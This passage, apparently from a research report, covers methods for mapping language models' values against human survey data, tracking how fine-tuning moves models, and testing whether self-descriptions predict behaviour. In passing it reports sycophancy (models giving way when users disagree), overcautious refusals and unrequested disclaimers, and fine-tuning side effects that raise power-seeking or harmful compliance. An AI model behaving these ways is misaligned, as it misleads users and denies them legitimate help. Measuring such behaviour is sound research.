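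Zhang and colleagues show their results in a picture where models form tight clusters at the edge of a large human cloud. They made it with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which works differently from MCA, although the picture resembles an MCA map. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, here the ten value scores. It then arranges the points in two dimensions so that linked points stay close together and unlinked ones move apart.

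The method preserves neighbourhoods well but not much else:

- The horizontal and vertical directions have no fixed meaning. No eigenvalue or contribution says which values they represent, and one could rotate the picture without losing anything.
- Long distances are unreliable. If one cluster is twice as far from the human cloud as another, its values need not be twice as different.
- The size of a cluster is unreliable too, because UMAP adjusts its idea of "near" to how densely packed the points are in each region.
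- A new point's position depends mainly on its nearest neighbours among the points used to build the picture. Zhang and colleagues anchored theirs on people, so a model unlike any person still has to go somewhere near the people it resembles most.

An MCA map also distorts distances when it leaves out axes, but the analyst can use each point's quality of representation to calculate how much. UMAP has no equivalent measure.

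The distances of 0.484 and 0.608 come from the ten original scores, so these problems don't affect them. But the measure of dispersion, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scores far higher than GPT-4.1-mini, is the size of an ellipse drawn in the UMAP picture. The higher score is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that Claude's answers vary more. The angles that Zhang and colleagues report for how written reasoning shifts a model's values also come from the picture, and should not be read as directions in value space. Running a PCA on the human respondents' ten scores and adding the models as supplementary points would give a picture with interpretable axes.

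### Chinese and American models

The most direct evidence on country of origin comes from *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire about moral concerns and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable. They asked each question 20 times and compared the models' average answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. Before comparing them, they standardized each respondent's ratings so that a general habit of giving high or low ratings could not affect the result.

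All the models in the comparison answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, on a scale where 1 is an identical pattern and 0 is no relation. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment. On the moral questionnaire, models and Americans both gave especially high ratings to caring for others.

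The measure is slightly biased towards Americans on the moral questionnaire, where even the average Chinese answers were closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But all 20 models leaned further towards Americans than those average answers did, so this bias can't explain the whole result. Refusals are a bigger concern, because five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V2, declined at least one World Values Survey question, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 attempts. Haslett and colleagues had to leave them out of the main analysis of that survey, which therefore covers 15 models. An MCA that treated "declined" as an answer category could have included them.

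The comparison included only two countries, so a model that is closer to Americans than to Chinese people isn't necessarily typically American. *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026), a news report for The Logic, describes a study by the Toronto company Transformer Lab that found leading models often reflected Canadian opinion more closely than American opinion. A people map with many countries doesn't limit the comparison to two.

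The language of the questions seems to matter more than where the developer is based. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models 260 World Values Survey questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. Haslett and colleagues also found that language mattered more than developer when they varied the language and told the models which country they were from. On the World Values Survey questions, a matching language raised similarity to a country's people by 0.042, a matching persona by 0.038 and a matching developer by only 0.008. Even so, they found that asking in Chinese did little to remove the models' American lean.

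*The Economist*'s map also gives some support to the view that origin matters little. *AI Worldviews*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are almost in the same place, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are at opposite ends of the secular axis. But 25 models form 300 pairs, so a few close pairs from different countries would probably turn up even if origin mattered. Shuffling whole families, as described earlier, would be a better test.

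Haslett and colleagues suggest several reasons for the American lean. About half the text on the web is in English, most developers train models to be harmless in similar ways, and some Chinese models may have learned from the outputs of American ones. A map should show a model's answers in English and in Chinese as separate points. Researchers who question Chinese models only in Chinese and American models only in English can't separate the effect of language from the effect of origin.

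### Do models share the human structure of attitudes?

A map built from people's answers places models by combinations of answers that go together in people. *The Economist*'s results hint that models may combine answers differently. In a second test, it used questions from a survey of American voters to place models on economic and social axes. The Grok models were more centrist than others on economics but just as liberal on social issues, and the only socially conservative model was DeepSeek V3.2. Among people, traditional values usually accompany conservative social views, yet Grok was traditional on one map and socially liberal on the other. This evidence is only suggestive because the two maps used different questions.

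More systematic evidence comes from studies in which models imitate survey respondents. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) had 28 models answer 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American study, while playing people with given demographic traits. They measured "constraint", or how strongly a person's opinions on different issues are tied together, partly by the share of variance explained by the first principal component. Constraint was substantially higher among the imitated people than among real ones. Controlling for demographic traits reduced it far more for the models than for the real people, so the models seem to have relied too much on the opinions expected of someone of a certain age, race or education.

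Barrie and Cerina then projected the models' answers onto dimensions derived from the real respondents. In the models' answers, the leading dimension was too prominent, and some of the weaker ones were missing. On an MCA map, such a population would be stretched along the first axis and flattened on the others.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found the same problem with three model families and three American surveys. In the models' answers, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in people's, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. Raising the temperature or adding life stories to the prompts weakened the correlations, but mainly by making the answers more random. With Qwen, the consistency of each imitated person's answers over ten days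 fell to 33–59% of the human level. A lower correlation therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned a more realistic structure.

The problem also appears outside politics. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, models imitated people answering questionnaires about work, and scales that measure distinct things in real people collapsed into a single direction. This is compatible with the machine bias that Boelaert and colleagues reported, because a model's average opinion can vary erratically from topic to topic while the differences between the people it imitates follow one simple pattern.

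### The wrong pattern at the right strength

Structure can also be wrong when its overall strength looks right, as in Ma and colleagues' study of musical taste. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 together imitated each respondent to a 2012 American survey 60 times, producing 554,940 simulated respondents. The survey asked which of 17 kinds of music people liked, and Ma and colleagues calculated Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, for each of the 136 pairs of genres.

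The average association across the 136 pairs was 0.247 for the simulated respondents and 0.264 for the real ones, so tastes seemed about equally connected in both groups. But the strong associations were in different pairs, and the simulated and real values correlated at only 0.06.

| Pair of genres | Association in people | Association in simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Country and bluegrass | 0.33 | 0.80 |
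| Hip-hop and bluegrass | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Blues and classic rock | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Classical and opera | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Cramér's V doesn't show the direction of an association, so the 0.61 for hip-hop and bluegrass could mean that simulated fans of one tend to like the other or tend to dislike it. The simulated values also pool three models whose respondents answer differently overall, which can create associations that none of the models has by itself. Claude's respondents, for example, liked jazz about half as often as GPT-4.1's. Still, a correlation of 0.06 is so low that these problems are unlikely to hide a good match.

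The models also exaggerated the link between taste and class that Bourdieu made famous. Income was almost unrelated to liking classical music in the human survey, but the models overstated the relationship 16-fold. A social map built from these simulated people would show a highbrow elite that barely appears in the real data.

All of these studies compare characters played by a model, and the differences between models answering for themselves could have another structure. There is much less evidence about that structure, although the dominant component Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires suggests that it may also be simpler than the human one. The studies of imitated people show that models can get individual averages roughly right while connecting attitudes in ways people don't. Researchers should therefore test whether the structures match before using human axes.

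### What a mismatch does to projected models

In the example with 30 questions, the second axis of the people map has an eigenvalue of 0.077 and separates people who are progressive about sexual morality but conservative about the economy from people with the opposite combination. After Benzécri's correction, the first axis accounts for 92% of the inertia and the second for 8%, so an analyst might reasonably report only the first.

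Suppose two models have these opposite combinations on all 30 questions. Both have a coordinate of 0 on the first axis, the centre, so they would look like identical moderates there even though they disagree about everything. On the second axis they are at +1 and −1, each 3.6 human standard deviations from the centre. An axis that is minor for distinguishing people can therefore be the most important one for distinguishing models.

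The projection is still correct in such a case, because each model's progressive and conservative answers do cancel out on the human scale. But a model's position may be less useful for prediction than a person's. If someone is far towards the progressive end, we can guess their views on issues the survey didn't cover, because those views tend to go together in people. If they don't go together in models, a model's position summarizes the answers it gave but is a poor guide to its other answers.

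Three checks can show how serious the mismatch is:

1. Calculate the quality of representation of each model on the people map. If the first two axes represent most people fairly well but most models badly, the models differ from the average person mainly in ways that are minor among people.
2. Place the models on all the axes of the people map and run a PCA on their coordinates. This finds the two directions along which the models differ most. If these capture 50% of the variance among models and the first two human axes capture only 15%, a people map hides most of the differences between models.
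3. Compare the people map with the model map, using the answer categories they share as the points to match. Besides the overall Procrustes distance between their maps of real and imitated Singaporeans, Lam and colleagues calculated Tucker's congruence coefficient for each axis, which is 1 when the categories have the same relative positions on both maps. It shows whether a poor match comes from one axis or from both.

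The last comparison needs a baseline, because a map of 60 respondents is imprecise even if they are all human. The analyst can draw 60 people at random from the survey a few hundred times, compute a map for each sample and compare it with the map of everyone surveyed. If the model map matches that full map much worse than nearly all the sample maps do, the models probably have a different structure. A slightly worse match is only weak evidence of this, since related models provide less information than 60 unrelated people.

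The first study proposed above can use the same 30 World Values Survey questions for both maps. Each country should have the same total weight on the people map, so that countries with large samples don't determine the axes. If the two maps' structures match, the people map is enough for most purposes, and its axes can keep their human names. If they don't match, the people map should only show how models compare with people, and the model map should show how models differ from one another.

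## Measuring how fine-tuning moves a model

Supplementary points can also track one model through its training. Developers save copies of a model at intervals, called checkpoints, and each checkpoint can answer the questionnaire like any other model. The distance between two checkpoints on the map shows how much the training between them changed the model's answers.

### Placing checkpoints on a fixed map

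The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the map from a fixed set of reference models, such as the 60 in the first study. Leave out the model under study and its relatives, because they would help define the axes that measure their own movement.
2. Ask every checkpoint the same questions, with the same wordings, option orders and settings.
3. Place each checkpoint as a supplementary point with the transition formula.
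4. Subtract the earlier checkpoint's coordinates from the later one's.

The displacement on an axis is

Δ = Σ (p′ − p) y / (Q√λ),

where the sum runs over all answer categories, p and p′ are the shares of the model's replies in a category before and after training, and y is the category's coordinate.

Suppose training changes a model in the ten-model example from AAA to AAD. Only its answer to question 3 changes, and the coordinate of that answer on axis 1 goes from +0.95 to −0.95. The model therefore moves by −1.90/(3 × 0.976) = −0.65 on axis 1, from 1.08 to 0.43. Both answers have a coordinate of 0 on axis 2, so the model stays at 0.41 there.

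The closest existing work to this procedure is by Parikh, who compared training stages of open models with the 105 models in the one-word census. Parikh measured how unusual each checkpoint's answers were in bits, where each extra bit means the answers were half as likely among the other models. The final version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3.57 bits on Parikh's own computer and 1.90 through a commercial service, a gap large enough that it could easily be mistaken for an effect of training. If the reference models answer through commercial services and the checkpoints run locally, the analyst should run at least one released model both ways to measure the difference.

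### How much movement is noise

Asking the same checkpoint twice gives two slightly different positions. If its answers vary as much as those of the whole reference set, the standard error of each coordinate is about 1/√(NQ), where N is the number of replies per question and Q is the number of questions. With 30 replies to each of 30 questions, the standard error is 0.033 for a coordinate and 0.047 for a displacement. On an axis with an eigenvalue of 0.2, 0.047 is about a tenth of the standard deviation between models, so sampling noise should rarely hide an important shift. Resampling each checkpoint's replies, as in the stability tests, gives a more exact standard error.

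Training also adds random variation, since two runs on identical data can produce different models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans and repeated each run with three random seeds. They scored each model by the share of its answers that matched the Democratic majority, among those that matched either party's. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the type of training. They always used the model's most probable answer, so none of this variation came from sampling.

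Showing that one released checkpoint differs from another only requires a displacement larger than the sampling noise, but showing that a particular dataset makes models more permissive requires several training runs. With three seeds, the average displacement has to be about 2.5 times the standard deviation between seeds to be statistically significant, and with five seeds about 1.2 times.

The measurement also needs a control, because fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model somewhat. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained models to rate one value as unimportant. They trained a control model in the same way on the same prompts, but with the original model's ratings. Subtracting the control's displacement from that of the other models leaves the part due to the changed ratings.

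### Base models as a starting point

A path through training would ideally begin at the base model, but base models often can't answer a questionnaire. The three that Liu and colleagues used chose the first option listed for at least 94.9% of the questions, so the researchers did not interpret those answers as values.

Reversing the options in half the requests does not solve this, because it only splits such a model's answers evenly. In the ten-model example, an even split puts the model at 0 on axis 1, where it looks like a moderate. Any lean at the next checkpoint would then seem to come from fine-tuning, even if the base model already favoured that side in a way the questionnaire couldn't detect.

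Parikh's results suggest that counting a model's answers can overstate how much fine-tuning changes which answers it favours. When OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from base model to its first fine-tuned version, the share of its answers that matched the panel's most common answer rose from 23% to 54%. Parikh then compared the probabilities that each version assigned to about six leading answers, which doesn't require the model to produce a usable reply. Both versions ranked the most common answer first in 68% of categories. Much of the apparent change came from the model learning to give usable replies and more often choosing the answer it already ranked first.

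For questions about values, the analyst could compare the probabilities of written-out answers, such as "justifiable" and "never justifiable", instead of option numbers. If reordering the options still changes the base model's most probable answer on most questions, the model's position on the map means little, and the path should start at the first fine-tuned checkpoint.

### Movement the axes miss

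The map's axes describe how the reference models differ, so a change in some other direction barely shows. For example, when a model moves from AAA to AAD, the squared distance is 4/3, or 1.33. Axis 1 accounts for 0.42 of this and axis 2 for none. The remaining 0.91 is on axis 3, where the model moves from 0.04 to 0.99. That axis has only 3% of the inertia, so most analysts would leave it out.

The axes capture only part of some changes. If the model's answers change from AAA to ADA, the squared distance is 5/3, and the three axes account for exactly half of it. No reference model agrees with one of the first two questions and disagrees with the other, so the map has no direction for that difference.

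Narrow fine-tuning probably causes many changes of this kind. Suppose a questionnaire has 30 yes/no questions, the reference models divide evenly on each, and all the questions count equally towards the first axis. A model that answers yes to everything is at +1 on that axis, and one that answers no to everything is at −1. If fine-tuning reverses three of the first model's answers on a single topic, the model moves 0.2 along the axis. The square of that movement is 0.04, which is one tenth of the squared distance of 0.4 that the model moves across all dimensions.

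The simplest remedy is to measure the whole distance from the answers themselves:

D² = (1/Q) Σ (p′ − p)²/f.

Subtracting the squared displacements on the retained axes from D² gives the movement outside the map. Each question's contribution to D² shows where the change occurred, which is often enough to name it. However, noise always increases D². With 30 replies to each three-option question, two sets of answers from one unchanged model have an expected D² of about 0.13. The baseline should therefore be the D² between repeated sets of answers from the same checkpoint.

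*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* shows how a summary can hide change. It measured how far 741 checkpoints of 30 open models gave way when a user disagreed with their moral verdicts. Between the base and final versions, the average tendency to give way typically changed by only 0.11 on a probability scale. But the questions on which models gave way changed a great deal, and models trained from the same base gave way on different questions. Although these are reactions to pressure rather than values, a model's position on a few axes also summarizes many answers and could hide the same kind of change.

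Another remedy is to rebuild the map with the checkpoints as active rows and compare it with the original by Procrustes rotation. The checkpoints together should have the same weight as a single model family. An axis that appears only on the new map describes something training introduced.

### Multiple factor analysis across stages

If several models have public checkpoints from the same stages of training, researchers can use multiple factor analysis to study all the stages together. Brigitte Escofier and Jérôme Pagès developed the method in the 1980s for tables whose columns form groups. Here each row would be one model, and each group of columns would hold the models' answers at one stage, such as the base model or the final version.

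The analysis starts with a separate MCA for each stage. It then divides the weight of each stage's columns by that stage's first eigenvalue and analyses all the columns together. This reweighting prevents any stage from contributing more than 1 to the inertia of any axis. Without it, a stage with one very strong dimension, such as base models' preference for the first option, could determine the whole map.

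The first eigenvalue of the combined analysis is between 1 and the number of stages. With four stages, a value near 4 means the same leading dimension separates the models throughout training, while a value near 1 means the stages share no leading dimension.

Each model also gets one partial point per stage, based only on its answers at that stage. As *Multivariate Analysis of Mixed Data* (2014) explains, the model's overall position is the average of its partial points. Connecting these points in stage order gives the model's path.

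Multiple factor analysis centres each stage on its own average, so it shows only how models move relative to one another. If fine-tuning made every model more permissive by the same amount, the paths would show no movement, but the fixed map would show the shift. Multiple factor analysis also needs the same models at every stage, and a dozen models give at most 11 axes.

### What supervised fine-tuning changes

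Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small Llama and Qwen base models through this stage. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed.

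SFT changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly changed the probability of a neutral reply but raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, although neither dataset was meant to teach values.

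Liu and colleagues controlled the data more precisely. They chose OpinionQA questions on which two groups of Americans had different majority answers, and built 11 training sets in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They then trained three base models using five sequences of methods. All five began with SFT, and four continued with direct preference optimization (DPO), group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or both. DPO raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. GRPO rewards answers that score better than others the model gave to the same question.

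If 70% of the examples favour one group and the trained model favours that group 85% of the time, training has amplified the majority by 15 points. The table averages this figure over the three models and three pairs of groups, defined by party, education and religion. The scatter between seeds is for party only, on questions covered in training.

| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | Other questions | Scatter between seeds |
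|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 | 2.3 to 4.2 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 | 2.5 to 6.4 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

All five sequences amplified the majority on questions that the training covered. On other questions, the models still leaned towards the majority, but less strongly than the training data did. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, their answers nearly matched the proportions in the training mixture, even on covered questions. How far fine-tuning moves a model on the map therefore depends on whether the map's questions resemble the training data and whether the model reasons in writing before it answers.

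A more serious problem is that the effect of the training mixture usually reversed when Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, to prefer certain option numbers rather than the opinions next to them. A map that averages both option orders would cancel much of this preference, so it might show a much smaller shift than the table suggests.

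Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, provide better evidence that training can shift a general preference. They used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, one at each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism, and averaged the results over both orders of the options. Models trained towards one end soon chose the action at that end for nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics left out of the training. The models also showed this preference when they answered in their own words.

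With further training, the models became less able to answer from the opposite perspective when told to. Their default answers wouldn't show this loss. An analyst could add two supplementary points for each checkpoint, one for its answers under each instruction, and see whether the two points move closer together as training continues.

Fine-tuning on survey answers can change one value much more than the others. Nie and colleagues wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and had three models rate them from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a version of each model to rate that value's statements 1 and keep its original ratings for the rest. On new statements, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.26 to 2.57 points, depending on the model, while ratings of the other values changed by 0.18 to 0.56. Because the models were trained to keep their ratings of the other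 nine values, this doesn't show that the values are independent in these models. In a correspondence analysis, a model trained this way would probably move a short distance along the map's main axes and much farther along the remaining axes.

### Why studies of preference training disagree

After SFT, developers usually train a model on pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues found that this changed models' stances little. They used two popular public datasets and three methods: DPO, a simpler variant called SimPO, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which rewards the model's answers but penalizes it for departing from its starting point. On abortion, immigration and climate change, the probabilities of supportive, neutral and opposed replies mostly changed by 0.2 or less. Exceptions included a rise of 0.27 in the probability of supportive replies on climate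 change with SimPO.

Other experiments found large effects from preference training. The difference is mainly in the data:

| Preference data | How the paired answers differ | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets, used by Bhatia and colleagues | Mostly in length, tone and style | Mostly small |
| Synthetic pairs, by Bhatia and colleagues | One supports a position and the other opposes it | Large with DPO, modest with SimPO, almost none with PPO |
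| Survey answers, used by Liu and colleagues | They are the majority answers of two groups | Follows the mixture of opinions |
| Cultural dilemmas, used by Dierking and colleagues | They are at opposite ends of a cultural dimension | Large |

A model can learn almost nothing about values from a pair of answers that express the same ones. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by creating pairs with opposite positions for 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO raised the probability of supportive replies about immigration by 0.53. When the opposing answer was preferred, the model moved only partway toward opposing replies, because SFT had already made supportive ones more likely.

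Liu and colleagues found the same resistance. After they trained models to favour one party, DPO with a balanced mixture of both parties' answers left the models close to where they had been. Making a strongly partisan model neutral with DPO required a clear majority of the other party's answers, whereas a second round of SFT needed only a roughly balanced mixture.

The training method also matters. PPO hardly moved the models even on the synthetic pairs, whereas Dierking and colleagues shifted a Llama model with a similar method. The likely reason is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Bhatia and colleagues got larger shifts when they weakened it, as did Dierking and colleagues. Dierking and colleagues also calculated the reward for both options on every question, while PPO learns only from the answers the model gives.

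So preference training can change values, but the usual public datasets provide little signal for doing so. It can also affect how readily a model agrees with the user. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how strongly a user's stated opinion raised a model's agreement. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect grew from 19 to 42 points, with the sharpest rise at the DPO stage. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, preference training also partly shaped which questions OLMo 3 7B Instruct gave way on. Using the SFT checkpoint to predict the final pattern removed 53% of the prediction error, and using the DPO checkpoint removed about 92%. A movement during preference training may therefore reflect a change in answering habits rather than values, so every checkpoint should also answer the reversed and content-free questions.

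### Side effects and a common drift

Changing one value in a model can also change others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried to strengthen 24 traits one at a time, including cooperation, narcissism and caring about the user, in Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used methods ranging from instructions and examples in the prompt to SFT and GRPO, and a language model scored the replies. The average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the target trait.

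Surprisingly, SFT that taught cooperation also made the models more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues did a separate training run for each trait they changed, with only one random seed, so individual side effects are less certain than patterns that recur across many runs.

They then treated the altered versions of each model as a population of 73 to 89 respondents and ran an exploratory factor analysis of 19 traits. Three factors explained about half the variance, and they matched closely across all three models. One linked narcissism, power-seeking and risk-taking, another contrasted caring and agreeableness with punitiveness, and the third linked honesty, cooperation and following rules.

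These factors, like differences between personas, may not match the axes that separate independent models. If the reference models differ mainly in something else, such as how often they decline to answer, the map could miss most of the usual effects of fine-tuning. An analyst with many fine-tuned versions of one model can check this by running a PCA on their displacements and comparing its leading directions with the map's axes.

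Hunter and colleagues also found that SFT moved each model in a characteristic direction, whatever the target. On average, training Qwen3.5-9B on other traits made it claim sentience more, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user. These shifts closely resembled the difference between this model and its base model, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits, or 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale, so fine-tuning seems to undo some of the earlier post-training.

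This explanation is probably incomplete. Training on neutral data produced much smaller shifts. For example, claims of sentience rose by 0.15, compared with 0.72 for the average trait. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on neutral answers written by three other models. The Llama model moved towards whichever model had written its training data, clearly in two cases and weakly in the third. A common drift may therefore come partly from using one model to write all the training sets. Both the base model and the model that wrote the data are useful reference points on a map of fine-tuned models.

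Liu and colleagues found weaker inheritance when they trained small models on answers that teachers with opposite leanings gave to reasoning, general-knowledge and mathematics questions. The teachers' scores differed by 63 points on average, and the small models' scores differed by 2 to 6. A map based on 30 questions would hardly show a difference that small.

### Testing the predictions on open models

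These experiments lead to different predictions for a map, and each needs its own comparison:

| Finding | What the map should show | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT sets values, and ordinary preference training changes them little | A long step from base model to SFT and a short one afterwards | Every public checkpoint of the same model |
| Preference training matters when paired answers express different values | A longer DPO step with contrasting pairs | One SFT checkpoint, trained further on ordinary or contrasting pairs |
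| SFT amplifies the majority on covered questions | Disproportionate movement on those questions and less on others | One base model, trained on mixtures of 50%, 70% and 90% |
| Fine-tuning causes a common drift | Displacements with a shared direction, towards the base model | An assistant, its base model and several unrelated fine-tuned versions |
| Survey training changes one value and leaves the rest | Little movement on the main axes and more outside them | A base model, a control and a version trained on one value |

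To test for drift toward the base model, the analyst can calculate the cosine between each fine-tuned version's displacement and the direction from the assistant to its base model. A cosine near 1 means the two point the same way, and one near 0 means they are unrelated. The calculation should use all the axes and be repeated with "declined" made passive. If the cosines then fall sharply, the drift is mostly a decrease in refusals.

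The first prediction can be tested with existing models. OLMo 3 7B has two versions, Instruct and Think, that were trained from the same base model with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and five RL-Zero versions that were trained with reinforcement learning alone. If SFT sets values, Instruct and Think should have moved away from the base model by their SFT checkpoints, while the RL-Zero versions should have stayed closer to it. The study of sycophancy suggests that this might be true, because the base model predicted 33% to 94% of the RL-Zero versions' patterns of giving way, but at most 15% on similar measures for versions that had gone through SFT.

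A second comparison is possible between Meta's Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 and Hermes 3, which all start from the same base model. If they are as far apart on the map as unrelated models, post-training affects their positions more than their shared base model does.

The four stages of OLMo 3.1 32B and the intermediate checkpoints of Tülu 3 bring the total to 22 checkpoints. Asking each of them 30 questions 30 times takes 19,800 requests, about a third as many as the original study. Each version has only one public training run, so the analyst can't measure how much results vary between seeds. If SFT moved OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 all a long way, that would be fairly convincing evidence of a real effect, but a difference between two of them could be due to chance in training.

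## Checking the map against what models do

The stability tests compare a model's answers only with its other answers. A model that consistently describes itself as cautious, whatever the wording and option order, will pass them all, even if it gives reckless advice when a user asks for help. A map can therefore be highly repeatable and still predict models' behavior poorly.

### Self-description and behaviour in 25 models

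The most direct test is Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier studies had found that models' scores on human personality tests predicted their behaviour poorly, but those tests cover traits that may not suit a language model. Contreras wrote 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. For 240 of them, the model gave a rating from 1 to 5 to a statement about itself, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 described a scenario and offered four possible replies. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

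Exploratory factor analysis of the 240 statements gave five factors:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (refusing ambiguous requests)
- boldness (giving original, confident, opinionated answers)
- verbosity (adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help)

The first 15 runs and the last 15 gave nearly the same factors, with a congruence of at least 0.957 for each. This is an easy test to pass, because both halves contain the same models answering the same questions. Contreras also dropped one developer's models at a time, and the factors mostly stayed similar. Verbosity was the least stable, and its congruence fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models.

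To measure behaviour, Contreras sent 20 ordinary requests to each model five times, which produced 2,500 replies. The requests allowed the behaviour being measured but did not require it. One asked for restaurant recommendations, which a model can give with or without strong opinions. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five factors. Three language models rated the full set, except for replies from their own developers' models. The table shows how the scores correlated across the 25 models.

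| Factor | Self-description and people | Self-description and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves correlated little with either group's ratings. The average correlation was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings can't explain such a low figure, since a perfect predictor could still have reached 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. Guardedness is the clearest failure because its human ratings were the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it 1.92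 standard deviations above average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the maximum possible given measurement noise, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-described verbosity was only weakly correlated with reply length (0.12). If the link is real, it probably has more to do with unrequested additions than with length.

On responsiveness, models' self-descriptions followed the model judges' ratings much more closely than people's ratings. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.042), and Contreras did not correct for testing several factors. If the difference is real, a researcher who checked a questionnaire only against a model judge would wrongly conclude that it predicts people's ratings. So it is worth paying for human ratings of at least some replies.

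The models' scores on statements and scenarios were also nearly uncorrelated. Contreras wrote both for each of 12 topics, and the average correlation was −0.067. With only five scenarios per topic, noise may have hidden a weak link. But a map based on statements could look quite different from one based on scenarios, so it would be sensible to write a scenario version of each of the 30 questions in the first study and compare the two maps before measuring any behaviour.

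The test covered only 25 models, several from the same families, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50. The 20 requests include only four per factor, and Contreras wrote them for an earlier set of topics, so they may not have brought out the behaviour well. The factors also describe how a model assists people rather than what it values, so a model could describe its own caution inaccurately and still give advice about divorce that matches its stated view of divorce.

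### When a gap matters for a map

Other studies have tested material closer to values. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned 155 questionnaire statements on traits such as empathy and impulsiveness into 2,262 situations in which someone needs advice. Each situation has two possible actions, one of which fits the statement. Twenty-five models gave advice in their own words, and another model identified which action each reply recommended. The models' self-reported values predicted their recommendations poorly. For instance, models often agreed that one should think before acting, then recommended the impulsive option. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour in concrete scenarios.

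These gaps do not necessarily make a map misleading. If every model rated itself 20 points less impulsive than its advice, the order of the models would be unchanged. A map becomes misleading when models with similar questionnaire answers behave differently, so Contreras's correlations across models are more relevant than the average gap.

Behaviour also varies with the setting. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, the same model's behavioural profiles in different registers (kinds of language, such as formal or casual) correlated at 0.76 on average, ranging from 0.37 to 0.97. We should not expect a questionnaire to predict a model's behaviour in one register better than its behaviour in another register does.

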